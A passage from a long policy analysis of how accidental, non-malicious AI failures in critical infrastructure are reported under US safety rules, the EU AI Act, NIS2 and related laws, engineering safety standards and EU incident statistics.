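But the directive makes an unexplained malfunction reportable only if it is under investigation "as a possible cybersecurity incident", so the result may depend on who looks at it first. The 24 hours for reporting begin if the security team sees the readings and opens a case, but not if the control-room engineers assume that the model has drifted and call the vendor. An operator with a more suspicious security team will therefore report more benign AI failures, even if its models are no worse.

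As under CIRCIA, the event no longer counts once the operator establishes that nobody interfered. CISA may therefore have an early report of an AI failure that turns out to be outside its remit, while PHMSA, the pipeline safety regulator, receives no report because too little gas escaped to require one.

### When the AI only advises a human

Much of the AI in these sectors advises a person who makes the final decision. That person's role seldom changes whether a harmful event must be reported, because the safety rules depend mostly on the event's effects, but it can change the cause recorded in the report.

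Suppose an AI assistant in a reactor control room recommends the wrong valve, an operator follows the recommendation, and the reactor shuts down. The plant must report the shutdown to the NRC in any case, and its written report must give the cause of each component failure, system failure or personnel error, if known. It would be easy to report this as personnel error, because the operator made a visible mistake while the assistant ran normally and produced a fluent recommendation.

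The plant must also give the manufacturer and model number of each component that failed. If it does not regard the assistant as a failed component, it need not name the product, and another plant searching the reports for that product may find nothing. Even if the plant names the product, the model number may not identify which version of the AI model was running that day.

For every root cause related to human performance, the NRC's rule also requires the plant to discuss "the cause(s) and circumstances". An honest answer would include what the AI assistant recommended, how much time the operator had, and whether anyone had trained the operator to question it. The narrative could therefore contain the facts even if the category is wrong. That helps someone studying one report closely, but it is much less useful for counting AI failures across hundreds of reports.

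PHMSA's accident forms have a similar weakness. The main causes they list include corrosion, excavation damage, equipment failure and "incorrect operation". If a controller caused an accident by closing a valve on an AI model's advice, "incorrect operation" would be a natural choice. Operators of liquid pipelines also report whether a computer-based leak detection system was working and whether it helped to detect the accident, which could reveal a missed leak. But their answers would not show whether the system used AI, or whether it missed the leak because its model was bad or because the leak was too small for any system to detect. The FRA's cause codes also separate human factors from signal and equipment failures.

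Human error is sometimes the right label for such an event. If the assistant displayed a clear warning that its data were out of date and the operator ignored it, correcting the operator's decision may be most useful. The label is misleading when most trained people would have followed the assistant's advice. In that case, retraining one operator leaves the same model in use, and other operators could be misled by it.

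Near misses may go unreported because a person who rejects an AI system's bad advice has done the job correctly and may see no error to report. Of the four sectors, aviation is best placed to record these cases because its reporting system already encourages staff to describe hazards they corrected themselves. Even in aviation, a controller who rejects several poor suggestions in a shift may come to see them as normal and stop reporting them.

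### What aviation and nuclear regulators propose for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has addressed AI advice most directly. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people and those that work with them as a team. In its 2024 guidance, the agency expected developers to record enough data to explain afterwards how a system behaved and interacted with its user.

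Such a recording would help with the reactor assistant as much as with a cockpit tool. Investigators could see the advice, the reply and the time between them, instead of relying on the memory of a person who may face blame. But EASA's proposals mainly cover how companies design and approve AI, and leave reporting to the occurrence rules. They will improve reports only if airlines and air traffic providers keep the recordings and attach them to their reports.

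The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan describes uses ranging from AI that gives people insights to AI that operates without them. The agency later commissioned an assessment of where its rules might not fit AI. None of the ten changes that Hale lists from the September 2026 rulemaking proposal specifically concerns AI, although the planned revision of defect reporting could affect suppliers of AI tools. A plant would therefore still have to describe a failed AI adviser in categories the NRC created for equipment, procedures and people.

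## The EU AI Act's reporting duty for critical infrastructure

The EU AI Act has a reporting duty specifically for AI, so a company does not have to fit a model's mistake into a category that regulators created for hacked data or broken pumps. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to national authorities, whether or not anyone attacked the system. But the duty will probably produce few reports about critical infrastructure, because many control-room AI tools are probably not high-risk, few outages do the kind of harm that triggers the duty, and draft EU guidance leaves most of the remaining cases to other laws.

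### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk

Under point 2 of the Act's Annex III, an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55, these systems are included because their failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life. The recital's examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

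The recital excludes components that companies use solely for cybersecurity. An AI tool that scans a grid's network for intruders is therefore not a safety component, although it could cause a benign failure by mistaking a control command for an attack and blocking it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component can qualify because it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or because its failure endangers them. A system used only for non-safety tasks, such as optimising performance, does not qualify unless its failure "would endanger health and safety".

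The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out two months before this amendment and take a narrower view. They treat an infrastructure system as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. These are some of their examples:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason in the draft guidelines |
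|---|---|---|
| Forecasts electricity demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Warns the grid control centre of likely outages | No | One precaution among several |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdowns | Yes | Listed without a separate explanation |
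| Senses pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | Recital 55 gives it as an example |

### Forecasting, maintenance and dispatch models

A forecasting model is probably not high-risk under the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission accepts that a wrong imbalance forecast could lead to poor dispatch, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it excludes the forecast because the link to harm is indirect.

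Maintenance models are harder to classify. The guidelines count a system that detects worn parts as a safety component if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. But they exclude the pipeline tool in the table, and a similar tool for roads, because other safeguards would still work if the AI failed. Classification seems to depend on how much the operator relies on the model. A utility that replaced its routine inspections with an AI maintenance scheduler would have a stronger reason to treat the scheduler as high-risk than one that used the scheduler alongside inspections.

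The guidelines give no example of a dispatch model, which decides which power plants run. Its main purpose is to match supply and demand at low cost, which looks like optimisation. The guidelines also tell companies to consider backup systems, and a grid has relays that automatically disconnect customers before a shortage damages equipment. On that reasoning, a dispatch model is not a safety component.

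The amended Act provides a good argument for the opposite result. Relays that protect the grid by cutting off customers do not protect a customer who needs electric heating or a home ventilator. If a dispatch model's error could leave a city without power during severe cold, the model's failure would endanger health, whatever its purpose. The Act's text carries more weight than the draft guidelines, which are not binding. However, the Omnibus also aimed to keep the high-risk category from growing too wide, so a regulator might require a more direct link between the error and the injury. The vendor blog Secure Privacy expects final guidelines by the end of 2026.

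For an infrastructure system to be high-risk, the guidelines also require that a government has identified the company using it as critical under the CER Directive. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small local utility. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the combined conditions as "a narrow gateway".

### What makes an incident serious

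Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

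The Act's definition does not require a particular cause, and it does not mention data or integrity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a system as malfunctioning if it does not perform as intended or as its provider stated. Its examples include misclassifications and "significant drops in accuracy". These describe a bad forecast and model drift much better than the NIS2 definition does.

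The effect threshold, on the other hand, is very high. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. It can be serious if it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activities, so a large blackout would probably qualify. For irreversibility, the guidance looks for lasting damage, such as:

- physical infrastructure that has to be rebuilt, or specialised equipment that is not readily available
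- contaminated water, soil or air
- essential records that nobody can reliably restore
- a substation, rail junction or similar site that would take years to repair or replace

Most power cuts end when operators reconnect customers, so very few would qualify as irreversible disruptions, though no one appears to have published a count. Even very large blackouts can be reversible. Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power in April 2025, and operators had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. A blackout like that would qualify only if it also caused lasting damage, for example by destroying large transformers.

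Failures in water systems may reach the threshold more easily. If an AI controller released untreated sewage into a reservoir, the contamination would suggest that the disruption was irreversible, even if the controller worked normally the next day. An incident in which an AI agent deleted a utility's only copy of essential records could also qualify.

The OECD's proposed definitions use the words "serious and irreversible" only for a higher level, the serious AI incident. The AI Act requires reports only at that level, so it excludes short, recoverable failures from which other operators could learn with little harm done.

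An outage could still be reportable if it led to one of the other results. Under the guidance, serious harm to health includes a condition that requires a hospital stay. A 20-minute power cut that stopped one patient's ventilator and put the patient in hospital could therefore be a serious incident, even though a day-long blackout that hurt nobody and damaged nothing might not be.

### Who reports, and how quickly

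The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the company that uses it. In the cold-spell example, the provider is the software vendor and the deployer is the grid operator. An operator that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report must arrive within two days for an irreversible infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The provider can send an incomplete report first, and the European Commission expects one if it is still unclear after two days whether a disruption is irreversible. An authority may therefore receive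 reports of some outages that turn out to be reversible.

Article 26(5) separately requires an operator that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the operator takes over the provider's duties.

Together, these periods can use up the entire two-day deadline. Suppose a grid operator learns of an irreversible disruption at noon on Monday and emails the vendor at noon on Tuesday. If the vendor has not answered by noon on Wednesday, the operator becomes responsible for the report, two days after learning of the disruption. Article 73 counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so the report could already be due.

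After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The guidance mentions software updates, modified logs and overwritten training data. The rule is useful for AI because a vendor that quickly retrains a faulty model can destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

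Making the provider responsible for reporting also has an advantage over most infrastructure rules, because the provider knows which other utilities use the same model, and a utility reporting its own outage may not. However, the provider may know little about the outage and has a commercial reason to blame the weather or the operator.

### When another law replaces the duty

Article 73(9) removes most of the duty for providers of Annex III systems who are subject to other EU laws with equivalent reporting obligations. Under the AI Act, these providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

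The European Commission treats the reporting duties in the CER Directive, NIS2 and, for financial companies, DORA as equivalent to those in the AI Act. It reasons that the infrastructure sectors in point 2 of Annex III are all subject to the CER Directive and NIS2, so providers of AI in those sectors have to report only fundamental-rights incidents under the AI Act. One of its examples is an AI system that decides whose power to cut during a shortage and uses a proxy for household income, so that poor areas lose power most often. The provider would have to report that under the AI Act, but not a failure that blacked out the whole city.

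The guidance may go further than the Act allows. Article 73(9) depends on whether the provider is subject to an equivalent law, while the guidance is based on the sector in which the system is used. A small software company that sells dispatch models might not be subject to NIS2 or the CER Directive, even if all its customers are. Under the Act's wording, that company would still have the full reporting duty.

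The guidance is also inconsistent. Another passage says that an incident reported by a provider under NIS2 for severe operational disruption should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI failure caused it and the disruption is irreversible. That passage would have little purpose if infrastructure providers had to report only fundamental-rights incidents. A later paragraph says that the relationship between the AI Act and other reporting laws, including NIS2, will be specified.

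The text is a draft, so the Commission can still fix these problems. It published the draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

### Does the deferral leave a gap?

If the draft's interpretation is right, an AI failure could be exempt from reporting under both the AI Act and NIS2. The AI Act would leave the failure to NIS2, which would require a report only if a wrong answer from a working model compromises integrity.

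One reply is that NIS2 is broad enough to cover the failure, because it applies whatever the cause and its term "integrity" may include accuracy. Another is that if NIS2 does not cover wrong outputs, its reporting duty is not equivalent to the AI Act's for those failures, so Article 73(9) should not apply to them. The second reply seems stronger because it does not depend on what "integrity" means. But Article 73(9) compares reporting obligations in general, and a regulator could treat two obligations as equivalent even if they do not cover exactly the same events.

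The CER Directive closes much of the gap for large outages because it applies whatever the cause. Under the draft classification guidelines, every company using high-risk infrastructure AI is also a critical entity, so nearly all of them would have to report a large outage under that directive. Digital infrastructure companies are the exception, but NIS2 covers most of their outages as a loss of availability.

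A failure that hurts someone without interrupting the service is more likely to go unreported under these laws. Suppose an AI system that monitors a gas network misses a leak, and an explosion kills a maintenance worker while customers still receive gas. The death would normally be a serious incident under the AI Act, but the draft guidance would remove the duty to report it. The CER Directive would not apply without a significant disruption, and whether NIS2 applied would again depend on the meaning of "integrity". Workplace safety rules would probably still require a report, but that report might not lead anyone to examine the model.

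Even when another law requires a report, that report may not serve the same purpose as one under Article 73, which the draft guidance describes as an early warning system for harmful patterns in high-risk AI. A report under the CER Directive comes from the operator and concerns the disruption. Unless the recipient passes it on, the authority that supervises AI products may never learn that three utilities had trouble with the same model.

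### The four versions under the AI Act

The table assumes that the dispatch model is high-risk, that a vendor supplied it and that the relevant duties already apply. The last column covers a separate duty in Article 26(5). If an operator has reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system.

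| Version | Serious incident under Article 73? | Risk notice under Article 26(5)? |
|---|---|---|
| A: 400 MW lost for 20 minutes, known model error | No, unless it seriously harmed people, property or the environment | Probably, if the error could recur and endanger people |
| B: human overrides the model in time | No | Possibly |
| C: weeks of drift erode reserves | No | Possibly, once the operator finds the drift |
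| D: same outage as A, cause unknown | Same as A, if the model is a likely cause | Possibly, if the operator has reason to suspect the model |

In version A the power comes back after 20 minutes, so the disruption is not irreversible. If someone was seriously hurt, the vendor would have to report the injury within 15 days, but under the draft guidance Article 73(9) would probably remove that duty too. In version D the reporting duty depends on whether the AI system probably contributed to the harm, so the operator doesn't have to establish whether there was an attacker.

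The risk notice is the most promising part of the Act for versions B and C, because it applies even if no harm has occurred. Article 73(9) limits only reports of serious incidents, so it should not affect these notices. But the requirement to stop using the system may discourage operators from sending them. A grid operator that relies on the model during a cold spell has a strong reason to decide that one bad forecast does not amount to a risk.

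### Dates after the Omnibus

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Omnibus left that date unchanged for provisions without a date of their own (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), and Article 73 has none. But the European Union postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, along with the operator's duties in Article 26, to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 73 probably has no practical effect on infrastructure AI, because no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet.

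The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that sold its first dispatch system in 2026 could therefore sell the same design in 2029 without taking on the reporting duty. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining a model on new data is a significant change in design. If it is not, a retrained model could behave quite differently from the original and remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

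Reports about infrastructure AI will go to national authorities. The Omnibus made the EU's AI Office solely responsible for many systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, but not for the infrastructure systems in point 2. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The single reporting portal is part of a different Digital Omnibus proposal, which covers data and cybersecurity laws. The EU had not agreed on the portal as of October 2026. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), Germany said it had developed a shared position on the portal with France, Italy and the Netherlands. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows that governments were still revising the text in May. The law firm Taylor Wessing does not list the AI Act among the laws covered by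 the original proposal, so a company would have to report a serious AI incident separately even if the EU adopts the portal as proposed.

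## How engineering standards divide safety from security

Engineering standards apply before an AI system fails, while a company designs and tests it. They influence whether anyone recognises a wrong answer as a failure, though they do not create duties to report incidents. The two dominant families of standards in industrial control are IEC 61508, which deals with safety systems that fail without an attacker, and IEC 62443, which deals with attackers. An AI failure that no attacker caused belongs under IEC 61508, but that standard assumes that engineers can write down in advance what a system should do.

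### How IEC 61508 turns a hazard into a number

Engineers start by listing hazards, such as a pressure vessel bursting. They estimate how often each could happen and how much harm it would do, then decide how much risk to tolerate. If the normal controls leave too much risk, they add a safety function, such as a sensor and controller that shut a valve when the pressure gets too high. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets a target failure rate.

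The form of the target depends on how often the plant needs the function. According to the UK safety regulator HSE, a low-demand function is needed no more than once a year, so engineers measure how likely it is to fail when needed. For functions used more often or continuously, they measure dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
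|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every ten years, and a burst is tolerable once every 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in 500 dangerous rises, which falls within SIL 2.

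An AI system can make a burst more likely without being part of the safety function. If a new AI controller lets the pressure rise dangerously every two years, the same safety function, which fails once in 500 rises, would allow a burst every 1,000 years. To get back to 5,000 years, the safety function could fail only once in 2,500 rises, which is SIL 3.

IEC 61508 also separates random failures from systematic ones. A valve sticking from wear is a random hardware failure, and engineers can estimate how often it happens from the records of many similar valves. Systematic failures, including software bugs, have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and engineers can remove them only by changing the design, procedures or something similar.

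IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A company may still claim the target failure rate if it meets all of the standard's requirements. For software, a safety integrity level (SIL) is therefore mostly evidence of careful development and only indirect evidence of how often the software fails.

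### Why a learned model fits badly

A model that misjudges unfamiliar cold has failed systematically, so a backup copy would make the same mistake.

Engineers normally prevent systematic failures by writing a specification and checking the software against it. ISO/IEC point out that in machine learning, the choice of training data takes the place of that specification. Under IEC 61508, a system has failed if it stops providing a required function or operates in some way other than as required. If nobody wrote down what a dispatch model should do at −25°C, it is hard to show that its output was a failure. This could also affect incident reports, which under the US nuclear rule, for example, are supposed to give the cause of each component failure.

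Fixes to an AI model are also hard to isolate. In ordinary software, engineers usually design safeguards so that they can test each one separately. But if they add training data to improve a model's behaviour in cold spells, they may also change its behaviour in heatwaves. ISO/IEC sensibly suggest checking that the test data cover every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis, with enough variations of each, but this does not cover a combination of weather and demand that nobody put in the analysis.

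Testing cannot easily make up for a missing specification. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in 500 demands, engineers need about 1,500 independent trials without a failure. No grid has records of 1,500 extreme cold spells. Simulation can supply more trials, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurately the simulation models weather and customers.

Engineers had similar doubts about programmable controllers in the 1980s. According to *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university textbook chapter (Lundteigen, 2026), many questioned whether these controllers could replace relays in safety systems. They worried that software was less transparent, that its faults could stay hidden for years and that it was too easy to change. The industry developed methods to deal with these problems, and IEC 61508 first appeared in 1998. The poor fit between AI and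 the standard may therefore be temporary. The main difference from AI is that engineers could write a specification for a programmable controller and trace its decisions through the code.

Nobody can list every input that might make a model fail, but engineers can often list the outputs that would be dangerous and block them. For example, a simple limiter can stop an AI controller from pushing the pressure above a fixed value, whatever the reason. Fixed limits work less well for electricity dispatch, because whether a generation schedule is dangerous depends on the next day's weather.

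### What the AI guidance allows, and its status

ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report, TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure its safety. Existing standards are enough for class I, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand. Class II needs extra methods. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are more likely to fall in class II or III.

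The report also sorts AI by its role:

- level A: the AI is inside a safety-related system
- level B: engineers use it only to develop such a system
- level C: it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly
- level D: it is outside and isolated, so it cannot affect the safety function

ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, as the pressure controller did. A dispatch model is probably similar, because its mistakes affect how often relays have to disconnect customers. Only level D allows a model to keep learning while in service.

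For AI inside a safety function, TR 5469 describes a design in which a supervisor watches the model's output and can switch to a simpler backup. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) recommends a human supervisor, with a separate component to monitor for drift. It also notes that existing functional safety standards do not cover several steps that AI requires, including training, drift monitoring and retraining decisions. However, a human supervisor is not always safer. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who does not see black ice and takes over because the automated car seems too cautious.

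TR 5469 is informative, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC are writing a successor, TS 22440, that contains requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the successor is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively address safety-critical AI. The comment period on the draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*).

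The third edition of IEC 61508 depends partly on that work. The 2025 draft of its general requirements covers class I software, but it covers class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although companies may apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. Voting on the edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still listed it as in development.

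### What changes when there is an attacker

IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but refers them to other standards, mainly IEC 62443, for the precautions.

IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, the connections between them. The company then gives each zone a target security level, based on the kind of attacker it should withstand:

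| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, the same specialist knowledge and high motivation |

These levels describe an attacker's skill and resources instead of failure rates because an attacker chooses when to act. If a controller fails only when two rare conditions coincide, a safety engineer might reasonably accept the risk. But an attacker who knows about the flaw can create both conditions at once.

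Level 1 is useful against some benign AI failures. Access controls that stop a technician from changing the wrong device can also stop an AI agent from opening a connection it has no permission to use. They don't stop a dispatch model from sending an instruction that is permitted but mistaken.

Attacks that trick a model into a wrong answer do not fit the security standards well either. ISO/IEC consider existing standards insufficient for these attacks, though they leave inputs that break software, such as those that overflow its memory, to existing security standards. A wrong answer from a working model therefore fits neither safety nor security standards well, whether or not anyone caused it deliberately.

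### ISO 21448: harm when nothing is broken

The car industry has separate standards for faults, for cyberattacks, and for hazards that involve neither. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the third kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". For example, a car's automatic braking system might mistake the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and brake hard on a motorway, even though the camera works, the software runs as its programmers intended, and nobody has interfered with it.

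ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise from an incomplete specification, inadequate system performance or foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun combined with a bridge. They reduce known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They search for unknown hazards through simulation and road tests, and continue searching after the vehicles are on the road.

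This approach suits the cold-spell example much better than a search for broken parts. The triggering condition might be three days below −15°C in a region with many heat pumps. The operator could use the model only in conditions that its training data cover well, and use a conventional forecast otherwise. Version B, which most of the grid's reporting rules don't cover, would count as discovering a triggering condition.

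No standard for power, water, rail or pipelines appears to do the same. In aviation, EASA's proposed specifications for trustworthy AI probably come closest. ISO's *Road vehicles*, a newer document on AI in cars, covers both insufficient performance and malfunctions, but it too applies only to vehicles.

Grid operators hold reserves to protect against bad forecasts, whatever caused the error. But they size those reserves partly from past forecast errors, and a new model may make larger errors in different weather. Utilities also have more difficulty than carmakers in finding unknown triggering conditions. A carmaker can learn from thousands of identical cars, while a utility has one grid and may see an extreme cold spell once a decade. It would have to learn from other utilities, which makes the absence of near-miss reporting a bigger problem.

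### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partner agencies address safety and security together in their guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise operators to plan how to respond when an AI system fails, and to include in their functional safety procedures the ways it can fail and how to bypass or replace it. They also advise operators to set performance thresholds below which they return to non-AI systems.

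The guidance is strictest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It is less strict about smaller predictive models, and notes that some modern controllers already run them for tasks such as detecting anomalies.

Vendors normally disclose security vulnerabilities to their customers. CISA recommends that AI vendors also disclose any indication that their product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A vendor that learned of one utility's cold-weather errors would then warn its other customers, even if no one had lost power. Because the guidance is voluntary, a utility would have to require this disclosure in its contract to make it binding.

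The guidance also says that current AI standards are mostly aligned with office IT. The three standards it highlights, all from the European standards body ETSI, are about securing AI, so an operator could follow all three and still not know how accurate a dispatch model should be in a cold spell.

### Does US cyber policy mistake data security for safety?

In *Beyond the IT Checklist*, a George Mason University paper, Jablonski, Wells and colleagues (2026) argue that a US operator can comply with every major federal cyber standard and still have equipment that cannot survive a failure or an attack.

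Some security measures can create hazards. Locking an account after three wrong passwords keeps intruders out but can also keep out an operator during an emergency. Setting up an encrypted connection can take longer than the 100 milliseconds that some safety controls allow.

To test the argument, Jablonski and colleagues collected 292 US policy documents from 2000 to 2025. They sorted the requirements by type and by whether they help a system anticipate, withstand, recover from or adapt to trouble. For systems that control physical equipment, they counted 125 clauses:

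| Phase | Clauses | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | 68 | Administrative requirements are the largest group |
| Withstand | 46 | 28 refer to general IT standards and 12 to engineering standards such as IEC 62443 |
| Recover | 8 | 7 concern incident coordination, such as notifying the government |
| Adapt | 3 | 2 are engineering requirements, for rail and dams |

The paper proposes three changes. Operators should trace each digital control to a physical hazard it prevents. They should write assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will return to a safe state. And they should build systems that can withstand an attack, with non-digital fallbacks such as mechanical interlocks. The paper also recommends federal subsidies to help cover the cost.

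The counts support a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. They show that US cyber policy contains little safety engineering, but safety regulators may require that engineering elsewhere. The collection grew out of a chart of defence cybersecurity policies, so it leans towards military documents and includes only the principal rules for other sectors. Even so, 32 of the 125 clauses, about a quarter, are engineering requirements. The recovery finding is weaker still, because one of the laws in that row, CIRCIA, is meant to inform the government about attacks and would be expected to require reports.

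Jablonski and colleagues also did the document coding themselves and have not yet released the full data. They acknowledge that they counted how often requirements appear, without measuring what operators do. A utility might have excellent mechanical safeguards that no cyber policy mentions.

The proposals do not depend on the counts. Non-digital fallbacks are the most useful of them for benign AI failures. A mechanical relief valve opens at the same pressure whether a hacker or a drifting model caused the rise. For a grid, though, the last fallback is often to disconnect customers, which prevents a wider collapse but leaves people without power. Hazard tracing has the same weakness as IEC 61508 if engineers try to list every cause. It works better if they list dangerous actions, such as keeping too little generation in reserve, and then look for what could cause them.

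Even if the problem is that people confuse safety with security, one joint process is better than two separate ones. A joint team would notice before installation that a lockout rule could lock an operator out of the controls. It could also respond to an outage like version D without first deciding which team was responsible. Jablonski and colleagues lean toward a joint process, since they want security controls to start from physical hazards.

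There are good reasons to keep some safety and security work separate. Security teams want to install patches within days, while safety teams may need weeks to retest a system after any change. ISO/IEC note that the properties that help a model resist attacks can conflict with those that make it functionally safe. In a merged team, the side with more staff or stricter deadlines could win these disputes by default.

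As a reasonable compromise, safety and security teams could share the hazard list, the fallbacks and the first response to an incident, but test separately. For the dispatch model, both teams would start from the same hazard, too little generation on a cold day. The safety team would then look for weather that could cause the shortage, while the security team would look for ways someone could cause it deliberately.

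## What incident statistics show about causes

Most of the serious telecom failures in the EU's official incident data involved no attacker. Telecom companies report significant incidents to national authorities whatever the cause, and the authorities send yearly summaries to ENISA. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) lists 188 incidents for that year, the most since the series began in 2012. The table measures damage in user hours, the number of users who lost service multiplied by the hours they went without it.

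| Root cause | Incidents | Share of incidents | User hours lost (millions) | Average per incident (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 | 4.8 |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 | 11.5 |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 | 24.2 |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 | 12.3 |

This is good evidence that benign failures reach cybersecurity authorities when the law requires reporting. The pattern is also stable. About 65% of the 1,930 incidents since 2012 were system failures, and 6% were malicious. Most of the malicious incidents in 2024 were physical: seven involved cut cables, three arson and three cable theft.

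The damage figures vary much more from year to year than the counts. System failures caused 88% of the lost user hours in 2023 but 31% in 2024, probably because a few very large outages can account for most of a year's total. Attacks still matter, since the average malicious incident in 2024 caused more than twice as many lost user hours as the average system failure.

The 2024 edition appears to be the latest. Future editions may not be comparable, because NIS2 replaced the EU's separate telecom reporting rules in October 2024.

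### Faulty updates and missing near misses

The category closest to a bad AI update is "faulty software change/update". It accounts for 29 incidents (15%) and 524 million lost user hours, about 30% of the total and more than any other technical cause. The report's opening summary gives slightly lower figures. In 2023 the category accounted for 2,731 million lost user hours, or 70%.

Of these 29 incidents, 13 are listed in the data under human errors as the root cause, with 341 million lost hours, and the other 16 apparently under system failures, with 183 million. The choice of category presumably depends on whether someone blamed the engineer who installed the update or the update itself. A retrained AI model that broke a network could be listed under either, so anyone who looked for such cases only under "system failures" would miss some of them.

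Of the 188 incidents, 178 were service outages and one was a near miss. A telecom company's own version B, in which an engineer overrides a bad model in time, would almost certainly be missing from these figures. Naydenov and colleagues explain that the national authorities agreed to focus mainly on outages, so the count mostly reflects what they asked for and doesn't show that near misses are rare. The report's example of a near miss, an attacker who ends up in a decoy network, would not encourage an engineer to report a wrong forecast that a colleague caught.

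Version C, where drift erodes reserves, fits slightly better. ENISA's category for incidents that affect only redundancy, such as the loss of one of two undersea cables, contains two incidents.

### What EU banks and insurers reported in 2025

The first yearly figures under DORA have a similar mix of causes. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 major incidents. Companies, which could choose more than one cause, attributed half of the incidents to a system failure or malfunction, 32% to an external event, 19% to a process failure and 12% to human error. Only 10% were cybersecurity incidents.

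Each affected company files its own report, so the total can exceed the number of separate failures. One outage at a supplier that serves many small banks can produce dozens of incidents.

Companies also record causes from their own point of view. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal produced a visible peak in the financial data, and for a bank a blackout is an external event. If a dispatch model had left a city without power, the local banks would correctly have reported an external event too, and no one could have learned of the model's role from their reports. Something similar could happen when a bank's software supplier installs a bad AI model, and failures at third parties caused 29% of the major incidents.

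The figures leave out about 15% of the major incidents that companies reported in 2025, because their final reports had not arrived by 5 February 2026. Companies file a final report after finishing their analysis of the root cause, so the figures probably under-represent failures that are hard to diagnose, which may well include AI failures.

### Why attacks overtook malfunctions in the EU-wide data

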